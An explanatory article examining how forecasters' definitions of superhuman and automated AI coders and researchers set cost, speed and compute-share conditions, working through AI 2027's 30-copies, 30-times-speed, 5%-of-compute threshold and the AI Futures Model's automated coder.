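# Cost, speed and compute-budget conditions in definitions of superhuman AI coders and researchers

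## What cost, speed and compute conditions are

AI companies, and people who forecast what they will build, use terms such as "superhuman coder", "automated coder" and "automated AI researcher" for the points at which AI takes over the work of AI research. Every definition of these terms includes some level of skill. Many also require the AI to cost no more than a human doing the same job, to finish the job many times faster, or to run in some number of copies on no more than some fraction of the company's computing power ("compute"). These extra requirements are the cost, speed and compute conditions.

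Two imaginary systems show why a definition might include cost, speed and compute conditions. Given a research coding job that would take a good engineer a day, both write a program as good as the engineer's. The costly system also takes a day and uses $3,000 worth of chip time, while the engineer costs the company $1,500. The cheap system takes less than an hour and costs a few dollars, and the company can run 30,000 copies of it at once on a twentieth of its chips.

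A company with the costly system has little reason to use it, except perhaps when it can't hire fast enough. A company with the cheap one effectively has many more coders than it employs. But both systems meet a milestone defined only as "an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can do".

### Cost and speed

Besides skill, a definition can specify how much a task costs, how fast the AI finishes it, how many copies run at once, and what share of the company's compute those copies use.

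Cost looks like the easiest of these conditions to define. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model's output comes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. AI companies charge outside customers by the token to use a model through an API, the interface that lets their software use the model. Multiplying the number of tokens a task takes by the price per token gives a cost per task.

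The price a customer pays differs from what the company pays to run the chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents (models that work through a programming job on their own, step by step) at more than $600 a day at API prices in mid-August 2026. The token bill also excludes the cost of human labor. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range at OpenAI needed a human to step in at least once. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI agents, points out that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. It adds that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labor.

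Whether an AI meets a cost condition can depend on how costs are averaged across tasks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI development, estimates the relative costs of AI agents and humans from a METR chart. The agents were about 30 times cheaper on the median task, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, presumably because a minority of tasks were expensive. They would therefore have passed a "20 times cheaper" test based on the median but not one based on the average.

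Speed also has two meanings. Token speed is the rate at which a model produces text, and task speed is how many times faster than a named human the AI finishes the whole job. Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly mean task speed, so an AI that is 30 times as fast needs a thirtieth of the time, however fast it writes or "thinks". Task speed can be higher or lower than token speed would suggest. An agent can finish sooner by writing a program in one go where a person would revise it several times, but an agent that writes a training script in seconds still has to wait six hours if the training run takes six hours.

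A speed condition also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. METR's comparison group consists of skilled contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, who start each task without prior familiarity with it. METR thinks their times probably overstate what a professional already familiar with the work would need. An AI that is five times as fast as one of these contractors may be much less than five times as fast as a company's best engineer working in code that engineer wrote.

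The time horizon is a common measure of an AI's skill, and despite its name it does not on its own specify speed or cost. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To find the 50% horizon, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. The agent may well have needed only a fraction of two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every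 time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

### Many copies or one fast one

A copy, or agent, is one running instance of a model working on its own task. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each continuously running session as one agent. A session needs no sleep, so it can run 168 hours a week, or 4.2 forty-hour workweeks. These hours don't measure output, and Li and Bye treat them separately from the speed and quality of the work. OpenAI also counted running time rather than output when it reported that its research organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every human workday in mid-August 2026.

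Thirty copies at human speed and one copy at 30 times human speed do the same number of human-days of work per day. Whether they are interchangeable depends on the work. In METR's example, solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, so copies can divide the problems among themselves. When debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a previously hidden problem. A chain of 30 such fixes that take a day each would take 30 days with any number of human-speed copies, but one day with the single fast copy. The fast copy can also solve the separate math problems one after another, so for the same total amount of work, speed is more useful than extra copies.

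Running each copy faster also takes more chips for the same total output, because fewer copies can share each chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) considers 1,000 hypothetical chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each step, every copy on a chip produces one token. The chip has to read the whole model from memory, 5 terabytes in this case, plus a store of intermediate results for each copy's text. All the copies on the chip share one reading of the model. With 440 copies on a chip, each step requires reading 16 terabytes, so a chip that reads 720 terabytes a second completes 45 steps a second. Each copy therefore produces 45 tokens a second, and the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.

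To get speed, Dean spreads the model over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. Each step now requires reading about 5.3 terabytes, split among the ten chips, and each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips now hold only 1,000 copies, 1/440 as many as before, each running 30 times as fast. Total output falls from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, about a fifteenth. If a definition fixes only the number of copies or only their speed, a company can meet it by trading away the other.

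### A share of the company's compute

AI companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, from about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 615,000 at SpaceXAI. Five percent of that is about 87,000 for OpenAI and 31,000 for SpaceXAI. A year earlier OpenAI had 386,000, and 5% would have been about 19,000. A condition set as a percentage of a company's compute therefore means very different amounts of computing at different companies, and at the same company a year apart. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly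 $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so 5% would be nearly $500 million for the quarter.

H100-equivalents are only a rough guide to how many agents a company can run, because they measure processing power, but running agents depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory. Dean's hypothetical chip is worth 100 H100s by processing power and 200 by memory speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× while computing power grew only 2.6×.

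A developer divides its compute among training models, running research experiments, serving customers and running AI workers inside the company. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development (R&D) and half to inference for its products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute spending in 2024 to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research.

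Dean's best guess is that in 2024 OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs, 33% for customers, 4% for experiments and 1% for AI workers. The training figure is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's, though part of the difference is probably that they count only final runs of released models. Outsiders don't know these shares well, and the categories are loose. For example, Dean lists compute for monitoring AI systems separately, so anyone applying a 5% limit on AI workers would have to decide whether to include the compute used to monitor them.

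Since all these uses draw on the same pool, running an AI worker on a chip has the opportunity cost of whatever else the company would have done with that chip. The company might have used it to run the experiments that the AI workers design. Dean's reason for keeping the workers' share small is that past some point a company would have plenty of research labor but too little compute to test its ideas. The company might also have used the chip to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that customer demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, though the estimate is very uncertain.

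An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute moves readily between uses. In August 2026 the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that fall. There was other work for those chips to do, so a limit on the AI workers' share of compute is in effect a limit on how much other work the company gives up.

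### Five kinds of condition

The definitions in use differ in which of these quantities they fix, and they fall into five kinds.

Human cost parity requires an AI to do a task for no more than a human would be paid to do it equally well. When Lifland and Jurkovic use METR's time horizon for forecasting, they add the requirement that the AI finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as humans do. Cost parity alone doesn't specify how many copies of the AI a company must be able to run, so a company with only enough chips for a dozen copies could meet it.

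Other definitions require the AI to outnumber and outpace humans by fixed multiples. In the best-known example, AI 2027's superhuman coder, a company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

A definition can also fix the job and the budget, and let the company choose how many copies to run and how fast. The AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, defines an automated coder as an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff without slowing the work, using 5% of the company's compute. This differs from requiring the AI to match human wages in cost. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and 5% of that is $2 billion. If it had 1,000 coders (a made-up number), replacing them could cost $2 million per coder each year and still fit the budget, whatever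 their salaries were.

A definition can instead require a certain effect on the pace of progress, such as AI research moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Any combination of skill, price and speed that produces this effect meets the condition. Cost still matters indirectly, because an expensive system would struggle to speed up research. But the effect also depends on the company using the AI, including how much compute it has for experiments, so the same model could meet the condition at one company and miss it at another.

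Some definitions have no cost condition. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system would meet the definition even if it cost ten times as much as the researcher.

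## AI 2027's superhuman coder: 30 copies, 30 times the speed, 5% of compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research during 2027. An important milestone is the superhuman coder (SC), which OpenBrain builds in March 2027.

Two of the forecasts that accompany AI 2027 define the superhuman coder (SC) in full. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when a real company will build an SC, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how quickly AI would improve from there. Lifland and Jurkovic count an AI system as an SC if a company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing AI research coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents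 must also be able to do coding tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

### What each clause requires

The definition covers coding only. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research on AI software into implementing experiments (writing, running and monitoring the code) and selecting them (thinking of ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results). A superhuman coder (SC) has to implement experiments, but humans can still select them. Forecasters call skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results "research taste". Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to have at least as much of it as the median researcher at a leading AI company, but their definition doesn't require any. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its human engineers after it builds an SC because it needs their research taste to manage the teams of AI workers.

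Speed means how quickly an agent completes a task. Lifland and Jurkovic measure time in working hours, so a job that takes the best engineer a 40-hour week should take an agent 80 minutes. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude time spent waiting for experiments and other delays unrelated to thinking, so a six-hour training run isn't included in an agent's time. A research project staffed by superhuman coders might therefore speed up by much less than a factor of 30.

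The words "on average" could refer to the average of the agent's speeds on each task or to its speed across all the tasks together. Suppose an agent does five one-day tasks 59 times as fast as the best engineer, and five others at the engineer's speed. The average of its speeds is 30, but it finishes the ten tasks in just over five days instead of ten, which is only about twice as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic add that the tasks should take the agents 30 times less time, which suggests that they mean total time, in which case this agent would not qualify.

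Different versions of the definition also count different groups of people. Lifland and Jurkovic multiply the number of research engineers by 30, while Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the number of researchers. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a reply from forecasters at FutureSearch, uses the number of human coders. If a hypothetical company had 1,000 researchers, 400 of them research engineers, it would need 30,000 agents under Kokotajlo and Lifland's wording and 12,000 under Lifland and Jurkovic's.

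Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they use the headcount they projected in 2025 for a company that doesn't automate its research. If they used actual headcount, a company that laid off half its researchers would need only half as many agents to reach the milestone.

An agent in these forecasts can consist of several running copies of a model. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, several copies attempt the same task in parallel and the agent keeps the best attempt. The definition sets the number of agents, and each agent can use as many copies as the compute budget allows.

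The company only has to be able to run this workforce on 5% of its compute, whether or not it actually does. A company with *C* H100-equivalents and *N* researchers can divide 0.05*C* among 30*N* agents, so each agent can use *C*/(600*N*). The same AI could therefore be an SC at one company but not at another with less compute per researcher.

The short versions of the definition omit these numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic summarize the superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer does, "while being much faster and cheaper". Kokotajlo and Lifland write "faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". An AI that did the best engineer's work three times as fast for a third of the price would arguably fit both summaries but fall far short of the full definition.

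### Where the 5% comes from

Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because it is roughly the share of compute that they expected AI companies to be spending on AI workers by the time they have an SC. They refer to Dean's projection of how a leading AI company divides its compute, in percent:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
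| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| AI workers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The AI workers' share of compute is 4% in 2026 and 6% in the first quarter of 2027, when OpenBrain builds its superhuman coder, so 5% is a round number in between. Dean then holds the share at 6% to leave enough compute for testing the workers' ideas, and the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%.

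The evidence for the AI workers' row is weak. Dean assumes that OpenAI used an average of about 1,000 H100s to run AI workers in 2024. As a check, Dean divides the resulting output among 1,000 employees and gets about 16 minutes of model time per employee per day, which Dean says seems reasonable. But 1,000 H100s are 0.4% of the 250,000 that Dean estimates for OpenAI that year, so the 1% in the table appears to be rounded up.

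Dean labels this part of the forecast a best guess, and it depends heavily on the rapid progress in the AI 2027 story. The 5% is therefore somewhat circular. The share reaches 6% because the story's company pushes to automate its research in early 2027, and the forecasters then use roughly that share to define when coding counts as automated.

A company that devoted 20% of its compute to AI workers could run 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer, using a system that needs four times as much compute as the SC definition allows. The company would have the workforce that the definition describes, but the system would not qualify as an SC.

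### The superhuman researchers inherit the conditions

The next milestone in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including selecting experiments. Like the superhuman coder, it must work at 30 times the speed and with 30 times as many agents. It must also be able to do the jobs of other top researchers whose skills complement those of the best one.

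After the SAR comes the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which must also meet the 30x conditions but is far more skilled. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the skill gap between researchers in doublings of the value of their labor. The gap between a SIAR and the best researcher must be twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one. If the best researcher's labor is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a SIAR's labor must be worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings).

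Kokotajlo and Lifland also surveyed a few friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that research goes 3.25 times as fast with the best researchers' taste as with the median researcher's. That number would make a SIAR about ten times as good as the best human.

A company can't build a SAR before it has an SC, because a SAR can do everything an SC can and the two have the same speed and cost requirements. If only the SC had the 30x conditions, a company could build an AI that matches its best researcher at everything but costs too much to run in large numbers, and it would have a SAR without an SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR or very close to one.

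The inherited conditions also mean that compute per task may have to fall more than once. If the first model with a top researcher's taste needs ten times as much compute per task as the SC did, it won't count as a SAR until it needs less. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to these forecasts, the main definition of a SAR is an AI that can fully automate AI research and development and make human researchers obsolete, with no such numerical conditions.

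### From 10 million chips to 50,000 agents

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the definition to OpenBrain, which has about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Five percent of that, or 500,000, would by their estimate run 200,000 copies of the model at about 400 tokens a second each. They treat these copies as 50,000 agents, each doing tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. They also project that OpenBrain will have nearly 1,700 human researchers, about a thirtieth of the number of agents, so the workforce just meets the definition.

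Each agent therefore consists of four copies and uses ten H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. With as many researchers as OpenBrain, OpenAI would have had about 1.7 H100-equivalents for each agent, so an AI would have had to be almost six times as efficient as OpenBrain's to qualify as an SC there.

The weakest step in the calculation is converting copies to agents. According to a footnote in AI 2027, the same 200,000 copies run on 6% of compute instead of 5%, with roughly eight copies per agent. That would make about 25,000 agents, half the number given in the story.

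The copies' speed is also hard to justify. The footnote in AI 2027 puts it at 30 times human *thinking* speed. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a human thinks at ten words, or about 13 tokens, a second. Thirty times that is about 400 tokens a second, the speed that Kokotajlo and Lifland use.

The 30 in this calculation appears to come from how fast the AI produces text, but the definition is about how fast it finishes tasks. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast as an engineer but needs twice as many thoughts to solve a problem solves it only 15 times as fast. Running several copies per agent might make up for this, but neither the story nor the forecast shows that four or eight copies would be enough.

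OpenBrain's numbers also imply a maximum cost for an SC. Dean projects that the leading AI company will spend about $100 billion on compute in 2027. Five percent of that is $5 billion, or $100,000 a year for each of the 50,000 agents. Each agent does the work of 30 top engineers, so a year of one top engineer's work costs about $3,300. A human engineer at $1,500 a day costs the company $375,000 over 250 working days, more than 110 times as much.

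In parts of their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic say the coder must be 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best humans. If that were the only condition, a year of this engineer's work could cost $12,500, almost four times what the 5% budget allows. In December 2025 they added a correction saying it would have been better to reason about speed and copies than about speed and cost.

Dean gives separate figures for each quarter of 2027, based on the 6% share. Multiplying copies by speed gives the total output in the last row:

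| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for AI workers (H100-equivalents) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Model size (trillions of parameters) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Tokens per second, all copies (millions) | 69 | 116 | 180 | 258 |

In the quarter when OpenBrain builds its SC, Dean has more copies than Kokotajlo and Lifland do, but each runs at only a little over half the speed of theirs. By the fourth quarter, the copies think a bit more than 30 times as fast as humans. Dean's summary, however, gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of the year, mostly on specialized chips. Output also rises less than fourfold over the year, which is surprisingly little given that the AI workers get 2.5 times as much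 compute and the model shrinks to a fifth of its size. These figures are best read as rough illustrations of the workforce's scale.

### Trading copies for speed

OpenBrain could run its AI workers faster than in Dean's table if it ran fewer of them. Dean's 1,000 hypothetical chips for 2027 could run anywhere from 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second to 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

Memory limits the number of copies. Each of these chips holds 17.8 terabytes. The 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes, and Dean reserves 1.8 for other purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes store intermediate results for the text that each copy is working on. Dean assumes that this text averages 20,000 tokens, which takes 25 gigabytes per copy and leaves room for 440 copies. An agent working through a large codebase may need to keep much more text in memory. With 200,000 tokens per copy, only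 44 copies would fit on a chip.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, limits the speed. In the slow setting, the chips read about 36 gigabytes for each token they produce. In the fast setting they read 530 gigabytes, because only ten copies share each reading of the model instead of 440. Total output is therefore lower in the fast setting, at 1.35 million tokens a second, about a fifteenth of the slow setting's 19.8 million.

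Moderate speeds reduce total output much less than high speeds do. Dean's figures for the first quarter of 2027 work out at 75 copies per chip, each running at 230 tokens a second, or 17.25 million tokens a second on 1,000 chips. Raising each copy's speed from 45 to 230 tokens a second therefore reduces total output by only 13%, while raising it from 230 to 1,350 cuts the remaining output by 92%.

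Kokotajlo and Lifland's workforce is also feasible on these assumptions. Their 200,000 copies would run on 5,000 of Dean's chips, 40 to a chip. If OpenBrain spread each instance of the model over seven chips, 280 copies would share it. At each step, the seven chips would read 5 terabytes for the model and 7 for the copies' text, and each copy would produce one token. Together the chips can read 5,040 terabytes a second, enough for 420 tokens a second per copy. This ignores the time needed to move data between chips, which Dean's estimates don't fully account for either.

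For higher speeds, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that OpenBrain has a small number of specialized chips that run copies at up to 2,000 tokens a second. Dean describes a likely candidate for 2027, a wafer-scale chip, made from a whole disc of silicon that manufacturers would normally cut into many chips. It reads its memory 47 times as fast as Dean's other projected chip but holds only 72 gigabytes. Storing the 5-terabyte model would take about 70 wafer-scale chips, at $3 million to $4 million each.

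The December 2025 correction to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast treats the SC's 30 copies at 30 times the speed as equivalent to a 27,000-fold increase in parallel labor, meaning workers who all work at the original speed. It squares the speed, so that making a worker 30 times as fast is equivalent to having 900 workers, and then multiplies by the 30 copies. Without the squaring, the increase would be 900-fold.

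By this rule, the 1,000 fast copies on Dean's chips are worth 900,000 slow ones, about twice as many as the same chips could run, even though the fast copies produce only a fifteenth as many tokens as the slow copies would. The moderate setting is better still, worth nearly 2 million slow copies. But squaring the speed is an assumption, and it probably suits long chains of dependent steps better than work that copies can easily divide up. If doubling the speed were worth only as much as doubling the number of copies, the 1,000 fast copies would be worth 30,000 slow ones.

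The definition doesn't let a company trade copies for speed to suit its work. Ten agents per engineer, each 55 times as fast as the best engineer, would be worth slightly more by the squaring rule than 30 agents per engineer at 30 times the speed, but they wouldn't meet the definition because there are too few of them.

### How arbitrary the numbers are

The forecasters explain the 5%, but they give no reason for either 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention earlier interviews, from March 2024, in which researchers asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of everyone at their company, all working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the similarity a coincidence. Thirty may be a convenient number for describing many more, much faster workers.

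A number other than 30 would have changed the forecast, though not dramatically. In the corrected estimates from Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, going from human cost and speed to 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed takes between 0.7 and 1.9 years. By the same method, requiring only 10 times as many agents at 10 times the speed would cut this by about a third, or three to seven months. Requiring 100 times as many at 100 times the speed would add about the same amount of time.

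The forecasters were far less certain about the skill an SC needs. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated what time horizon an AI would need on tasks like METR's, before considering the cost and speed conditions. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. The choice between 10, 30 and 100 copies adds much less error than this disagreement to predictions of when the SC will arrive. It matters more for deciding whether a particular AI is an SC, because an AI with the necessary skill could still cost three times too much to qualify.

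Lifland has since described the SC more loosely. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, from August 2026, Lifland imagined a company that makes 30 copies of each of its human coders and speeds them all up 30 times, without giving them any AI tools. The company has an SC if it would be just as happy with its AI workforce as with this human one. Lifland didn't mention the 5% compute budget, and compared the AIs with copies of the whole coding staff, which is a lower bar than copies of the best engineer. Since only the overall value of the workforce matters, ten very fast agents per engineer could now qualify.

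The interview also helps explain why the numbers of copies and agents don't quite match. Lifland told AXRP that much of the work on the compute forecast happened early and that the team basically carried the results over into the story. Small later adjustments to those numbers generally wouldn't change the story much. A workforce of 25,000 agents would have served the plot about as well as one of 50,000, but it would have been only half the size the definition requires.

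The team now forecasts the automated coder instead, which only has to replace the human coders and doesn't have to meet the 30-fold requirements for copies and speed. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Lifland calls the SC "similar but somewhat stronger", even though its workforce is worth 27,000 times as much parallel labor. Lifland argued on AXRP, however, that an AI able to replace human coders completely will probably be much better than they are at most tasks by then. If so, the first automated coder will already be partway to an SC.

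## The automated coder: replacing the staff on 5% of compute

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will take over AI research and how quickly AI will improve after that. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The AI 2027 forecasts had used the superhuman coder (SC), which requires that the company can run 30 copies per engineer, at 30 times the speed, on 5% of its compute. An AC has the same 5% budget but only has to match the human staff.

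The AI Futures Project noted in a footnote that the AC has a "weaker efficiency requirement", but didn't elaborate. The forecasters might prefer the AC because it fits the structure of their model, which divides the automation of AI research into three stages: AIs automate coding, then research taste, and finally they improve themselves without human researchers. The first stage ends with an AC, because from then on the company no longer needs people to write its code. There is no comparable turning point when a company becomes able to run 30 copies of each engineer at 30 times the speed.

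### How much weaker the requirement is

In the model's exact test for an AC, a present-day AI company replaces all its human coders with the AI, which can use 5% of the company's compute. The AI is an AC if the project then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The company can run any number of copies of the AI, at any speed.

The AC definition allows far more compute for each coder's work than the SC definition does. Five percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 H100-equivalents. If the company had 1,000 coders (a made-up number), an AC could use 87 H100-equivalents for each coder it replaced. An SC would have to run 30,000 agents on the same compute, with 2.9 H100-equivalents each. Each agent would also have to do the work of 30 top engineers, which leaves about a tenth of an H100-equivalent for each engineer's work. An AI that barely qualified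 as an AC would have to become at least 900 times as efficient to qualify as an SC.

In practice, the first AC may far exceed the minimum requirement on most tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 20x when a company first has an AC. The full model's median is 32x, which the three consider a little too high because a company can also use AIs for tasks that AIs do less efficiently than people.

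A simplified example shows how uplift could get so high before AI can replace the staff. Suppose AIs do 95% of the coding work almost instantly, and people do the rest. The engineers finish projects about 20 times as fast, but the AIs can't finish a project on their own if it needs the other 5%. Once they can do that part too, even slowly and expensively, they may be able to replace the engineers. By then they will have been far cheaper and faster than people at most of the job for some time, so the 5% compute budget matters mainly for the hardest tasks.

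The same example implies that a company wouldn't want to dismiss its coders as soon as it had an AC. An AI that barely qualifies is only as productive as the unaided staff, while the staff and the AI together might be 20 times as productive.

### What "present day" holds fixed

An AC has to pass its test "if dropped into present day", even if nobody builds it until 2030. This matters most for the compute budget. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. At that rate, 5% of its compute at the end of 2027 would be nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than everything it had at the end of 2025. An AI that needed all of that 5% to replace the coders would be within the budget in 2027, but it wouldn't be an AC as the December 2025 model defines it, because OpenAI couldn't have run it at the end of 2025 even with every chip it had.

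A company therefore can't turn an expensive AI into an AC just by enlarging the budget, but more compute can still help it develop a more efficient AI.

The clause also fixes the size and skill of the staff that the AI has to match so, as with the SC, layoffs don't make the milestone easier to reach. It fixes the work too, so an AC only has to handle the coding that the company does now, even if by 2030 the company's software is so large and complicated that today's engineers would struggle with it.

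However, the definition doesn't say which date counts as the present. If the present moves forward with each new forecast, the budget grows. An AI that needed 50,000 H100-equivalents would have been over OpenAI's 5% budget at the end of 2024 but within it a year later. Forecasts published several months apart might therefore use the same words for slightly different milestones.

### Laying off the engineers or giving up the AI

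The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AC more simply, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Like the exact test, this compares AI without people to people without AI, so the two tests will often give the same result. But the simpler test has no compute limit and doesn't mention the present day. It also depends on what the company prefers, which might not be the option that gets the most coding done.

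The tests can disagree when AI has become essential but people still do part of the work. Imagine that by 2028 a company has cut its coders from 1,000 to 100 because AIs do nine tenths of the coding. The remaining 100 people find out why large training runs fail, which the AIs do badly. If the company gave up AI, coding would slow to about a tenth of the original staff's pace. If it laid off the 100 people, more training runs would fail, but suppose the AIs could still work at 40% of that pace. The company would rather lose the people, so it has an AC by the simpler test. It doesn't have one by the exact test, because the AIs are much slower than the original 1,000 coders.

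An AI could also qualify as an AC by the exact test but cost more than the engineers it replaced. If it needed 5% of Anthropic's compute, it would cost about $2 billion a year, while the 1,000 engineers might cost $375 million. If it only just matched their pace, it would still qualify, but the company might sensibly keep the engineers and use the chips for something else.

A company that needed 15% of its compute to replace its coders, rather than 5%, might still choose the AI over the people, especially if it had come to rely on AI for most of its work. That AI would pass the simpler test but fail the exact one because it needs more than 5% of the compute.

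In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used the simpler test again but also described the AC in terms of hiring. Under this description, AIs alone can do every kind of coding task, and a company would "rather hire only AIs than only humans". This is closer to the exact test. The company with 100 coders left could imagine hiring 1,000 people again, and its AIs' trouble with failed training runs would count against the AIs.

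A company would have to take its coders off the project to run the exact test. Managers could answer the simpler question without doing that, but an answer of "we'd keep the AI" wouldn't show that the AI can match the staff, or that it can do so on 5% of the company's compute.

### Researchers and remote workers

The model's next milestone is a new version of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Under the AI Futures Project's exact test, a SAR placed in the present day must show as much research taste as the company's researchers would if each were as skilled as the best one. The test doesn't set a number of copies or a speed, but it lets the SAR use only 1% of the company's compute for this.

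A SAR must also be an AC, with a separate 5% budget for coding. The forecasters give coding more compute because AI companies now spend more human labor on it than on thinking of and choosing experiments. Using both budgets in full would take 6% of the company's compute.

Separating taste from coding makes the SAR much easier to reach. Suppose an AI has the best researcher's taste but works at human speed, and a company can run one copy per researcher on 1% of its compute. If the AI can also do the coding within its 5% budget, it now counts as a SAR. The 2025 definition would have required 30 times as many copies, each 30 times as fast.

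The SAR also has a simpler test, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The humans in this comparison are stronger than in the exact test, which uses the best researcher at one company. But the simpler test has no 1% limit, so an AI that beat the world's best researchers while using a tenth of the company's compute might well pass it.

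The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) comes next and has the same compute budgets as a SAR. Its lead over the best researcher must still be twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, but the forecasters now measure these gaps in standard deviations. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, they are about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a SIAR would have to be about 9.3 above it.

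The model also covers work outside AI companies. A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the best human experts at almost any cognitive task. In the exact test, it must be able to fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the US after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. There may not be enough chips to do all of these jobs at once, so it only has to be able to do any 10% of them at a time, using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

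The word "any" makes this condition stricter, because the AI must fit the most compute-intensive tenth of jobs into the budget, even if some jobs take 50 times as much compute as others. If the US had 10 million H100-equivalents and 40 million remote jobs, both made-up numbers, then 4 million jobs would share 5 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.25 per job, compared with 87 per coder in the OpenAI example. On these numbers, a TED-AI would have to run on much less compute per worker than an AC, as well as be more broadly skilled.

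Lifland and colleagues summarize TED-AIs as AIs that can automate all white-collar work. But under the exact test, the first TED-AI might be able to do only a tenth of remote jobs at once, and automating the rest would require more chips or a more efficient AI.

### What the choice of milestone does to the dates

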